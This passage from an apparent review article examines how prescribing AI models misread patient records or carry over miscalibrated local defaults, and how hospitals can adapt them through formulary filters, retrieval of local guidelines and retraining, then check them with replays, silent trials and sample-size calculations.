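A pregnant woman in the same study had two entries for the antidepressant venlafaxine, 225 mg once a day and 150 mg twice a day. The model added them up to 525 mg and recommended stopping both. The 225 mg prescription had replaced the other, and a note in the record explained that she was not taking them together. In the ramipril case, the model had treated separate parts of one dose as a mistake. Normand and colleagues classify both errors as misunderstandings of UK practice, but the venlafaxine case is a reading error, since the answer was in the record.

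### How many failures were miscalibrated defaults?

Only 30 of the 178 failures (17%) directly concern how British care works, and some of those are misread records, so the 86% doesn't show that models fail mostly because they don't know local practice. In three of the six examples the team published from this group, including the venlafaxine case, the model failed because it missed a note. One of the three involved a 95-year-old man with entries for both ramipril and quinapril, which do the same job. According to a note, he was getting ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock, but the model warned that the pair could damage his kidneys.

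That case also shows why the tester should first check whether the model read the record correctly. Adding a notice about the quinapril shortage to the prompt might well have fixed the recommendation, and the tester would then have blamed missing site information. But the error happened because the model missed a note in the record. It could miss the next patient's note too, and a shortage notice might not help because that note might be about something else.

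A miscalibrated default is a more plausible explanation for the model's urgent recommendation to start insulin in a woman with type 1 diabetes whose GP record contained none. She must already have been using insulin to be alive and reasonably well, and she probably got it from a hospital clinic whose prescriptions do not appear in GP records. In a health system where one record holds everything, a missing entry would suggest that she was not taking the drug. But even in this case, a careful doctor from any country could have worked out that she was already using insulin.

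The six examples were chosen to illustrate the category, not sampled at random, so they don't show that half of the 30 were reading errors. Miscalibrated defaults can also appear under the other headings. For example, the model said that an 80-year-old with blood pressure of 130–140 over 60–80 had untreated hypertension, and the team classed this as a failure to fit guidelines to the patient. American guidelines define hypertension as 130/80 or above, while British doctors generally use 140/90 in the clinic. The model could easily have been applying the American definition.

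The four published examples of thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines offer little evidence of imported defaults, although the full set of 11 seems the most promising place to look for them. In one, the model flagged 30 mg of the antidepressant citalopram as too much for a 49-year-old man, giving 20 mg as the maximum after the age of 45. Britain's limit for him is 40 mg. American labelling has a 20 mg limit, but only for people over 60, so the model's rule matches neither country's. In another, it recommended treating a first seizure, which international guidance also advises against unless the risk of another is high. In a third, it recommended a blood pressure drug based on an old clinic reading, although the patient's home readings were normal. It may have overlooked the home readings or given them too little weight.

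The fourth example may not be a mistake. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the reviewer objected that her ten-year risk score of 7.8% was below the British threshold of 10%. That threshold is for people who do not yet have heart disease. NICE recommends statins for people who do, whatever their score, so the model was probably right unless the reviewer had reason to doubt the diagnosis.

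Most of the overconfidence and unsafe sequences are neither reading errors nor miscalibrated defaults. For example, a patient shouldn't stop amitriptyline abruptly in either Liverpool or Boston. Some of the overconfidence may have come from the prompt, as Normand and colleagues acknowledge. It required decisive actions, and a referral counted only if the model specified what should happen. One example of a good answer in the prompt was to stop verapamil immediately when a patient also takes a beta-blocker. The one potentially severe failure was advice to stop verapamil immediately in a 76-year-old woman who probably needed it to control her heart rate. The reason for stopping it was different in her case, because she had heart failure, but the example may still have influenced the advice.

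### Limits of the NHS study

One clinician did all the marking, including in the statin case. That clinician disagreed with established prescribing-safety rules in 22 of the 73 cases the rules had flagged. Many of those disagreements were probably sensible, since a rule cannot account for everything about a patient, but a second reviewer might have judged some cases differently.

The reviewer could also see the model's answer while judging each patient, which makes agreement more likely. Reviewer and model agreed on whether a patient needed action in 95.7% of cases. The team calculated from the model's inconsistency between runs that a new run would agree with the reviewer in only 87.8%. They treat the gap of about eight points as a minimum estimate of how much the model's answer swayed the reviewer. The perfect sensitivity is especially suspect, because a reviewer who has just read that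 a patient is fine may not look very hard for a problem.

The records contained coded entries and a few short annotations, but not the free-text notes in which doctors explain their decisions. Some apparent failures of judgment may therefore reflect missing information, such as whether a frail patient had chosen to stop her heart drugs. The study also probably understates how often models would misread records in ordinary use, because a list of codes in date order is easier to read than a real hospital chart.

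The team tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because patient data could not leave a secure computing environment. That environment had too little computing power for the largest open-weight models. Of the four tested, gpt-oss-120b scored best, and the clinician marked only its answers. The division into 51, 49, 30, 25 and 23 therefore describes a single model from August 2025. Stronger models now exist, and there is no reason to expect their mistakes to fall into the same proportions.

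### Reading errors in longer records

Misreading is a bigger concern with tools that work with full hospital charts. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an evaluation of Epic IP Insights, which writes patient summaries inside the widely used Epic record software. Across a system of seven hospitals, the tool produced 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers built an automated detector that split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 statements. It flagged 11.79% of the statements as invented, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 statements.

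The detector disagreed with physicians on 9 of the 295 statements used to validate it. If all nine were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if all were misses, nearer 15%. Those 295 statements came from only five summaries, so even this range is rough. The rate also counts a wrong date and an invented drug equally. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so using 5.8% of them does not mean missing 94% of the important facts.

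Still, a prescribing model that received one of these summaries could start from several false facts about the patient, and from different ones if the summary were regenerated the next day. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

Such tools miss some information because of how they are designed. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego, built on the original GPT-4. It summarised only certain kinds of notes, and the notes and summary together had to fit within 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words). A long-standing patient's chart can be many times that length. An allergy recorded in a note that was not given to the model would be missing from the summary, however good the model was.

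Clinicians don't reliably catch these errors. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a trial of AI-written hospital summaries on 100 general medicine admissions. Junior doctors edited the AI drafts less than the physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

None of these studies measured prescriptions, so they can't show how many wrong recommendations start with a misread chart. The Kenyan safety review comes closer, because Agweyu and colleagues examined advice on treatment. They sorted the 50 records with invented or inaccurate content by type. In 14, the model had misidentified a drug or expanded an abbreviation wrongly. For example, clinicians wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", which the model read as "female genital circumcision". In eight, the model contradicted the notes. These are reading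 errors, but local shorthand caused at least one of them, so moving a model to a new site can cause reading errors as well as miscalibrated defaults.

In another eight records, the model misinterpreted a measurement. One patient had an oxygen saturation of 95%, which the model flagged as abnormal. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and that reading is normal. Agweyu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, but the model had the number right and the threshold wrong. The three-step test would separate the two easily. The model would restate 95% correctly, the flag should disappear once the prompt included the altitude, and it should come back if the tester lowered the reading to 80%. (The remaining 20 records did not contain enough explanation to classify.)

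### When the model misreads the research

A model can also misread the medical literature, even when it reads the patient correctly. OpenEvidence is a search tool that answers clinical questions from published research, and its maker claims that almost two-thirds of American physicians use it. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), researchers found that the tool gave wrong doses for a heart drug, one of them dangerously high, and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's health librarians, says earlier research had largely overlooked errors in summarising sources.

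The sources seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that the tool gave in answer to 150 prompts and could not confirm that any was invented. They did not check whether the references supported the answers, and the Wisconsin researchers found problems with that support. The Wisconsin team tested specific drug questions, so their findings show that such errors happen but not how often.

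A dangerously high dose is wrong at every hospital, so these errors are not miscalibrated defaults. They still complicate the second step of the test, because a model that receives the local guideline has one more document to misread. If the recommendation stays wrong, the tester should ask the model to quote the line it relied on, then check that line against the guideline.

Switching off web search also helps at this step. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. A model that finds an American guideline online while the British one is in its prompt may blend the two, and the tester could mistake the result for a default that the prompt failed to override. If clinicians will use the tool with search on, the tester should then repeat the step with search on.

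The test can't detect a mistake in the record itself. *Mount Sinai Study* (Pennic, 2026) reports that nine language models, given more than a million prompts, often repeated false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes, such as the claim that patients with bleeding should drink cold milk. A wrong allergy entry would be harder to spot. If a nurse once recorded an upset stomach as a penicillin allergy, the model would restate the allergy accurately, follow the local guideline for allergic patients and change its answer when the tester deleted the entry. The model would pass every step of the test, and the patient would still get a second-choice antibiotic until someone asked what had happened when they took penicillin.

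## Adapting a model to local practice

Once a test shows that a model's default is wrong for a hospital, the hospital can correct it in several ways. These require different amounts of local data, from a list of the drugs in the pharmacy to hundreds or more of the hospital's own records. Methods that use more local data tend to bring a model closer to what local clinicians do, which helps patients only where the clinicians are right.

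### Filtering by the formulary

A formulary filter deletes the drugs that a hospital can't supply from the model's output. If the model's probabilities add up to 100%, the filter then scales up the remaining ones until they do so again. When drug X is missing, the new probability of any other drug d is

p′(d) = p(d) / (1 − p(X))

Suppose the model gives X a probability of 80%, Y 15% and Z 5%. Removing X leaves 20%, so Y rises to 15/20, or 75%, and Z to 5/20, or 25%. The filter then recommends Y.

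This calculation assumes that patients who would have received X will divide between Y and Z in the same proportions as patients who never received X. But the two groups may differ. Perhaps Z is closely related to X, and doctors reserve Y for the 15% of patients who are allergic to that family of drugs. When X runs out, doctors will give Z to everyone who would have received X, so the correct figures are 85% for Z and 15% for Y. The filter's recommendation would then match the doctors' choice for only 15% of patients, and its log loss would be 1.22, compared with 0.69 for assigning each drug a probability of 50%. Rescaling would have failed in a similar way during the antibiotic shortages in Virginia.

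A pharmacist can fix this without any patient data by writing a substitution table. An entry that replaces X with Z moves all 80 points to Z. The table can also include drugs missing from the model's training data, such as icotinib in place of gefitinib. A filter can't add these because it only removes drugs.

Recommenders that choose several drugs at once may not suggest a replacement when a drug is removed. They give each drug a separate probability and recommend every drug above a cut-off. The probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so removing one drug doesn't raise the others. With a cut-off of 30%, removing X leaves Y at 15% and Z at 5%, and the model recommends no replacement.

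Filtering out drugs will not correct a model's doses or its threshold for acting. If a model prescribes antibiotics to too many patients with fever, removing one antibiotic just means those patients get a different one.

### Supplying the local guideline

A hospital can also give a language model its guideline with each question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the hospital's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This requires no patient records and leaves the model unchanged. Supplying the matching reference article improved the Gemini models' answers for patients outside the United States by 19 points, but the models always received the right article in that test, whereas a working system has to find it.

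Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, in *An antibiotic chatbot*, tested such a system on the guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals. It finds passages by matching keywords and by using a second model that recognises medical text with a similar meaning. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, then writes an answer from those passages on the hospital's own computers. Another language model marked the answers to 200 simulated questions:

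| Model | Oxford guideline supplied? | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 162 of 186 (87%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 21 of 186 (11%) |
| gpt-5.4 | No | 92 of 200 (46%) |

The chatbot declined to answer the other 14 questions, so it gave a fully correct answer to 81% of all 200.

An answer was correct only if it matched Oxford's guideline, and British hospitals disagree so much that an infection specialist from another trust might also lose marks without the document. The models' low scores without the guideline therefore do not mean that they were applying another country's defaults.

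Retrieval may matter less for guidelines that a model already knows. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested several models with and without passages from a German guideline in oral and maxillofacial surgery. Accuracy rose mainly in the weaker models, and the strong ones showed little or no clear gain, but the share of answers with invented content fell from 42% to 4%. At Oxford, even the much stronger gpt-5.4 got fewer than half the questions right without the guideline. Eyre and colleagues didn't report testing gpt-5.4 with the guideline, so it is unclear how many of the chatbot's remaining errors a better model would avoid.

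Of the chatbot's 186 answers, 14 were partly correct and 10 were wrong. Infection specialists also reviewed its answers to 66 human-written questions. Of the 57 questions that the guidelines covered, the chatbot answered 46 fully correctly and 10 partly correctly. About 86% of the answers contained nothing incorrect, according to EMJ, and the rest had errors such as unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses. A multi-stage version raised the fully correct share only from 81% to 84%.

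The guidelines did not cover the other nine questions, and the chatbot recognised this for only five of them. This may be the most worrying result, though nine questions is a very small sample. When the guidelines contain no answer and the model gives one anyway, the advice presumably comes from its general training. A doctor who knows that the tool uses Oxford's guidelines has little reason to suspect this.

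The chatbot also did worse on complicated cases, such as patients with poor kidney function. Their doses often depend on a second passage in the guideline or a calculation, so finding the right drug is not enough. Other chatbots have the same weakness. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available language models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury on continuous dialysis. The doses varied widely and often disagreed with the published evidence. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, reviewers rated 63% of a chatbot's antibiotic recommendations as optimal, compared with 94% of those from the hospital's stewardship specialists. Wrong dose adjustments for kidney impairment were among the most common harmful errors. A dose calculator alongside the chatbot might help more than a longer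 guideline.

A search can also miss the right document. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* reports that users distrusted a chatbot's answers more than its developers had expected. The developers attributed this partly to the chatbot's failure to retrieve some of the protocols they had loaded.

These studies assessed the chatbots' answers, whereas Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026) assessed what clinicians prescribed after using one, in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*. Ask Eolas is an addition to an app that about 80% of English hospitals use to display their guidelines. Forty-five clinicians at one site each used Ask Eolas, the ordinary app or the hospital's PDF guidelines to prescribe for simulated patients. All 15 with Ask Eolas prescribed correctly, compared with nine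 of 15 with the ordinary app and seven of 15 with the PDFs. Most of the errors with the PDFs were wrong doses or durations, often because a clinician had misread a complicated flowchart.

That is a large difference, but 15 correct prescriptions out of 15 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%. The paper reports P < 0.001 for both comparisons, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives about 0.002 against the PDFs and 0.02 against the app, so the advantage is still unlikely to be due to chance. "Correct" again meant matching the hospital's own guideline, so clinicians could have scored 100% by following an outdated one.

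### Retraining on local records

Many hospitals have too few records to train a good recommender alone, and a single model trained on all hospitals' records tends to blur the differences between them. *A Contrastive Pretrain Model with Prompt Tuning for Multi-center Medication Recommendation* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a compromise, a recommender called TEMPT in which the hospitals share most of the model and each has a small part of its own.

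The team used the American intensive-care database eICU and first measured how much prescribing differs between its hospitals. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two hospitals' distributions of prescriptions, P and Q, with the average of the two, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(d) log₂ [P(d) / M(d)] + ½ Σ Q(d) log₂ [Q(d) / M(d)]

The measure of difference between two hospitals is 0 if they prescribe every drug in the same proportions and 1 if they have no drugs in common. It is 0.40 for the invented hospitals A and B, which gave drug X to 80% and 10% of their patients. Most pairs of real hospitals were above 0.4, and some were above 0.8.

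These figures surely overstate the differences in prescribing norms, because the team did not match patients. A cardiac unit and a general unit would prescribe differently even if their doctors agreed about everything. Hospitals may also record the same drug in different ways.

TEMPT's training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from the diagnoses and procedures of patients at all the hospitals. It learns to predict items that the researchers have hidden from each list, and to match a patient's list of diagnoses to the same patient's list of procedures. In the second stage, the researchers freeze this shared part and train a separate output layer for each hospital on that hospital's prescriptions. They also train a few "prompts" for each hospital, which are strings of 300 numbers rather than words. These go in front of the patient's data to identify the hospital.

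The first stage never uses the prescriptions themselves, so the shared part learns about patients, while each hospital's drug choices come from its own records. A prescribing system would need a similar local component on top of a shared disease model. But one of the paper's examples of a procedure is "antiarrhythmic", a class of drug, so some treatment habits do get into the shared part.

The researchers compared TEMPT with a pooled model, trained on all the hospitals together, and with separate models for each hospital. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the drugs that doctors prescribed are near the top of the model's ranking:

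| Records at the hospital | Pooled model | Separate models | TEMPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.477 | 0.505 | 0.551 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.544 |
| More than 2,000 | 0.491 | 0.508 | 0.541 |
| All hospitals | 0.484 | 0.503 | 0.547 |

The pooled model was trained on about 82,000 records but did worse than separate models trained on an average of about 1,000 each. It had no input identifying the hospital, so it had the same problem as the pooled model in the example of hospitals A and B. TEMPT beat the separate models by 9.2% at the smallest hospitals and 6.4% at the largest, which makes sense because hospitals with few records have the most to gain from shared knowledge.

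The hospital prompts contributed little to this. With the shared part frozen and no prompts, the score was still 0.540. The task of guessing hidden diagnoses and procedures mattered far more. Without it, TEMPT scored 0.481, below the separate models.

Liu and colleagues removed every hospital with fewer than 400 records, which left 80 of the database's 208, so their results provide little evidence about very small hospitals. All 80 took part in the first stage of training, so the study did not test whether a hospital that joins later would gain as much. The team also divided the records at random and did not test on a later period in which a hospital had changed its drugs.

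More importantly, these scores measure concordance, so TEMPT's gain over the pooled model shows that it copies each hospital better, including any bad habits.

### Should a model work everywhere?

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks researchers ask too much of models when they expect them to work everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he distinguishes models based on biology, which should work for everyone, from those that depend on how a hospital operates. A model that predicts readmissions depends on admission rules, laboratory routines and discharge planning, so Shah would be suspicious if it worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

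Shah wants hospitals to share "recipes" for training and testing their own models, instead of sharing the models. Vendors have a financial reason to resist this, since it is cheaper to train one model and sell it ten times than to train one for each hospital. Shah says journal reviewers also push researchers towards models that are mediocre everywhere, by rejecting models that work well at only one hospital.

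*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, by Youssef, Pencina, Shah and colleagues, proposes a procedure for this. Each hospital would test a model before using it and again at regular intervals. The test would include a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but the treating clinicians don't see its output. The hospital would then tune the model on data from that trial. The paper notes that Epic, after criticism of its sepsis model, said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

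Prescribing falls on both sides of Shah's distinction. The kidneys clear a drug in the same way in both cities, but the pharmacy's stock and the local bacteria differ. The biological side can change too. Shah's example of a model that should work everywhere is an American equation for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, list this equation among models that gave wrong probabilities for a newer group of patients. It overestimated their risk, possibly because people now eat less salt and trans fat than the patients in the original data.

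That paper, which Shah also co-wrote, argues against adjusting a model to a site before finding out why the site differs. Suppose hospital B tests hospital A's model for predicting cancer recurrence and finds its probabilities wrong because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading, the original model will soon be accurate at B and an adjusted one will not. Likewise, a prescribing model tuned during a drug shortage would keep favouring the substitute after supplies returned.

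The two papers differ most over whether every hospital needs its own study. Youssef and colleagues want one before each local deployment. Swaminathan and colleagues reply to such proposals that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive-care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that 5,000 studies would cost too much. They think knowledge of causes transfers better between hospitals. For example, research studies record every relative with prostate cancer, while doctors in ordinary clinics tend to write down only the striking cases, so a family history in a clinic's records is a stronger warning sign. Once researchers know this, any hospital can allow for it without collecting more data.

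A small hospital probably can't do everything Youssef and colleagues recommend, but it can compare the model's answers with its own on a few dozen cases and look into why they differ. Neither paper justifies using an imported prescribing model without checking it locally.

The stronger objection to local tuning is that it teaches a model whatever the hospital happens to do. A silent trial doesn't avoid this if it judges the model by whether it matches what clinicians prescribed. OrderRex is a recommender that learns from past orders, and its creators ask in Atlas of Science's *OrderRex* whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". They answer that a patient's current alternative is often one doctor's personal experience, and that the experience of thousands of doctors may well be better.

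That defence doesn't cover a habit shared by a whole hospital. Adding Boston's prescriptions to the Taiwanese error detector led it to accept some opioid prescriptions that reviewers thought had no evident reason. Old records can also preserve care that a hospital has since abandoned. In Bangkok, the panel of oncologists rejected 15% of the treatments their own hospital's doctors had chosen a year or two earlier.

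### Deciding which differences to copy

The dispute becomes easier to settle if a hospital considers each difference separately. Research on variation in care offers a starting point. *Can feedback approaches reduce unwarranted clinical variation?* defines variation as unwarranted when it doesn't follow from the evidence or from patients' needs and informed choices. A framework by Sutherland and Levesque, which *What is quality in long covid care?* summarises, also considers capacity, meaning whether a service has the resources to do what the evidence supports. For a prescribing model, this suggests sorting differences into three groups:

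| Kind of difference | Example | Change to the model | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable constraint | The pharmacy has run out of piperacillin-tazobactam | Remove the drug and name a substitute until supplies return | The chief pharmacist, with the specialists who use the drug |
| Justified variation | A cystitis drug works against 76% of local samples, below the usual 80% minimum | Name another first choice in the guideline that the model receives | The hospital's antibiotic committee, using laboratory results |
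| Poor practice | Doctors give antibiotics to 83% of patients with acute bronchitis | None | Reviewers from outside the practice, using national guidelines |

Constraints are mostly matters of fact, so they need the least debate, but each one should have an end date. It also helps if the model still shows the drug it would otherwise have recommended. If it doesn't, clinicians may forget that the substitute was a second choice, and the hospital loses evidence it could use to argue for better supply. This matters most when the constraint is money. The hospital in Changsha couldn't make insurers pay for bevacizumab, but the insurers could later decide to cover it.

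Doctors should have a say in whether their own prescribing is justified, because they may know something about their patients that an outsider doesn't, but they should not be the only judges. The judgment is easy for treatments with a large benefit and little risk, such as aspirin after a heart attack. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* explains that the right rate for these treatments is close to 100% of eligible patients everywhere, so a hospital with a much lower rate should not pass it on to a model.

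A single change in prescribing can belong to two groups. The piperacillin-tazobactam shortage in Virginia was a constraint, but it didn't force doctors to choose cefepime over ceftriaxone, which the hospital's guidance favoured. The hospital should have removed piperacillin-tazobactam from a model's options and named ceftriaxone as the usual substitute, with cefepime for patients at risk of *Pseudomonas*.

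Other differences, such as Norwich's heavy use of pericyazine, are hard to sort because their cause is unknown. *From data to practice change* notes that even the most sophisticated measurements can't fully identify unwarranted variation. For these differences, a cautious hospital could keep the national guideline's default, let doctors override it, and ask them to record a reason. After a few months, the reasons might show which group the difference belongs to.

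The sorting is easy to apply to a substitution table or a guideline, because somebody has to write each entry. Retraining doesn't allow a choice for each entry, because the prescribing frequencies in a hospital's records combine all three kinds of difference. A hospital that wants a model like TEMPT could leave out of the tuning data any prescriptions it considers poor practice, such as antibiotics for uncomplicated bronchitis. It could also add rules that override what the model has learned. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* describes a pneumonia system that works roughly this way. The system retrieves similar past patients and relevant guidelines, then applies rules written by clinicians to limit the drug and dose. These rules can block poor practice found in the past cases, but only if the clinicians who wrote them recognised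 it as poor.

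## Checking a model at a new site

A hospital that has adapted a model to its own practice still has to check whether the model's advice suits its patients. It should begin with checks that involve no live patients and show clinicians the advice only at the end, so that it can find mismatches before they affect care.

### Comparing the two sites on paper

The check starts by comparing what doctors at the hospital can prescribe, and how they prescribe it, with the same list for the site that supplied the training data. The vendor should be able to supply the second list. A language model has no single training site, but the tests on conflicting guidelines suggest that American practice is a reasonable stand-in.

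| What to compare | A difference that would matter |
|---|---|
| Drugs, strengths and restrictions | The model recommends gefitinib, and the hospital stocks icotinib |
| Guidelines | The hospital gives 7 mg of gentamicin per kilogram, and the training site gave 5 mg |
| Tests | The laboratory closes at weekends, so a missing potassium result says nothing about the patient |
| Ordering settings | The training site's software pre-filled a low dose, so its records overstate how often doctors preferred it |
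| Codes and units | Doctors record blood clots in a field that the model does not receive |

The hospital then uses these differences to choose test cases. If the gentamicin doses differ, it looks for past patients who needed gentamicin, including some with poor kidney function, for whom the dose matters most. Some differences need no testing. If the pharmacy can't buy a drug, for example, the model shouldn't recommend it.

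### Replaying past cases

Next, the hospital runs the model on patients it has already treated and compares the recommendations with what doctors ordered. The input has to include only information that was available when the doctor placed the order. Diagnosis codes often arrive after discharge, and a model that receives them will perform better in the test than it could on the ward. The hospital should give a language model each case several times, since its answers vary.

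Recent cases are best, because older ones may follow a guideline that the hospital has since dropped. Even so, matching past prescriptions is weak evidence that a model prescribes well if those prescriptions were poor. *Surgical prophylaxis prescribing in Australian hospitals* (2025) reports that compliance with preventive antibiotic guidelines is still poor, especially for doses after the operation. Staff also didn't record the time of incision for one procedure in four. The antibiotic has to be in the tissue when the surgeon cuts, so for those operations a replay couldn't show whether the doctor or the model timed the dose better.

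A replay is good at finding gross mismatches quickly. If the model recommends the same unlisted regimen for 150 of 200 sepsis patients, the hospital can apply the three-step error test to a few of those cases and fix the cause before going further.

### Running the model silently

Old records are more complete than live ones because, by the time anyone extracts the records, late laboratory results have arrived and the coders have finished their work. A silent trial runs the model on the data that the hospital's systems deliver at the moment of the decision and hides the output from the treating clinicians.

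*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate sets of silent-trial data. The changes were in patients and records, so the same correction would not fix a prescribing model's defaults.

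Silent trials can also help a hospital choose alert thresholds and see whether the tool fits its routines, as McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. Most teams have used them more narrowly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUROC or similar scores, but far fewer checked the model's output against what turned out to be true of the patients.

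A hospital checking a prescribing model should also count the cases the model can't handle properly. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording missing data, delays and how often patients are unlike those in the model's training data. Delays matter because even a correct recommendation is useless if it arrives after the doctor has signed the order.

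Running the model silently creates an ethical problem when it flags a dangerous order, such as ten times the normal dose of a drug. Hiding the alert from the doctor prevents it from influencing the trial's results, but the patient may be injured. A sensible compromise is to have a pharmacist who isn't treating the patients review the most serious alerts and step in when one is clearly right, with the team recording each intervention.

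A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. The first weeks once clinicians can see the advice therefore need closer supervision than later weeks.

### Judging disagreements blind

When the model and the doctor disagree, local pharmacists and doctors are well placed to judge who was right, because they know what the hospital stocks and what its patients can manage. They should not know which answer came from the model, because in the NHS medication reviews, seeing the model's answer seems to have swayed the reviewer.

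Reviewers can easily recognise a language model's answer, so to blind them the hospital can reduce both answers to the same short form (drug, dose, route, duration and any tests) and put them in random order. Two reviewers should judge each pair independently. At least one should come from another hospital, or the panel may reject good advice because it is unfamiliar, as the panel in Bangkok may have done with some of Watson's choices.

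The verdict determines what happens next:

| Verdict | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Both answers acceptable | Nothing, though it shouldn't count the case as an error |
| Only the model's answer unacceptable | Find out whether the cause was a default or a reading error |
| Only the doctor's answer unacceptable | Leave the model alone and raise the case with the department |
| Neither acceptable | Both of the above |

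Suppose the model and the doctors agree in 240 of 300 cases. Reviewing the other 60 is enough to judge whether the model would improve on current care, because its advice would have changed nothing in the 240. But reviewers have to look at all 300 to show that the advice is harmless, since a doctor and a model can make the same mistake.

### How many cases

The number of cases depends on what the hospital wants to know. To estimate an agreement rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs about

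n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With expected agreement of 80% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cases. A margin of 10 points requires 62 cases, and a margin of 2 points requires 1,537.

Harmful advice is rarer, so it needs a different calculation. If the true rate of harmful advice is h, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, which is roughly 3/n:

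| Cases reviewed, none harmful | Harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that finds no harmful advice in 300 cases can't rule out a rate of about 1%. If the model advises on 500 prescriptions a week, that rate could mean five harmful recommendations weekly.

Both formulas assume independent cases, but prescriptions from the same doctor resemble each other. Suppose the 246 cases come from ten doctors, and the correlation between two cases from the same doctor is 0.05. The sample then carries about as much information as 113 independent cases, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to more than 7. Taking a few cases from each of many doctors reduces this effect.

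A 2026 evaluation of advice on antibiotics before surgery shows how little a small test can establish. Andrews and colleagues gave a language model 20 simulated operations and had local clinicians check its recommendations against guidelines. According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, every dose was correct, but only 70% of the timings and 45% of the citations were. Two of the 20 answers carried a significant clinical risk. The errors included leaving out an antibiotic against anaerobic bacteria and not recommending another dose during a long operation.

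Two in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, and the perfect score on doses is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. These results don't establish how common the two dangerous kinds of error are, but the study was still worth doing because it found them before any patient was involved, and a hospital can now test for them specifically.

### Rare drugs and small groups of patients

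An overall figure also hides how the model performs on uncommon drugs. If a drug is the right choice for 2% of patients, a random sample of 246 will include about five of them. Even if the model gives no harmful advice in those five cases, its true harm rate for such patients could plausibly be as high as 45%. Finding 60 such patients would require about 3,000 consecutive patients.

It is much quicker to search the records for the relevant patients. The search should include both patients whose doctors ordered the drug and those for whom the model recommends it, because searching doctors' orders alone would miss everyone to whom the model would wrongly give the drug.

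If a hospital deliberately picks unusual cases, it has to weight each group of cases by its share of prescribing when it calculates an overall rate. For example, it might review 150 cases involving common drugs and find 85% agreement, then review 150 involving rare drugs and find 50%. The raw average is 67.5%. If rare drugs make up 2% of prescribing, the agreement doctors would see in practice is 0.98 × 85% + 0.02 × 50%, or 84.3%.

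Small samples also make a model's error rate unreliable for particular groups of patients. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) moved models that predict death in intensive care between ten American hospitals, and compared how often the models missed deaths among minority patients and among everyone else. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, and its results looked quite unlike the others'. At the death rates common in these hospitals (roughly 4% to 9%), 74 patients would include between three and seven deaths, so one missed death would change the group's miss rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. For a prescribing model, the groups to sample separately would include pregnant women, children, people on dialysis and anyone else whose doses differ.

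### Why a good AUROC is not enough

*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* illustrates why a hospital shouldn't accept a model on its AUROC alone. The study trained each model on 1,631 intensive-care stays at one hospital and tested it at the others. The median AUROC was 0.801, which many people would consider acceptable.

The calibration was worse. Singh and colleagues measured it with the calibration slope, b in

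logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, so low risks are really higher than the model's figure and high risks are really lower. The median slope was 0.853, and a quarter of the results were below 0.725.

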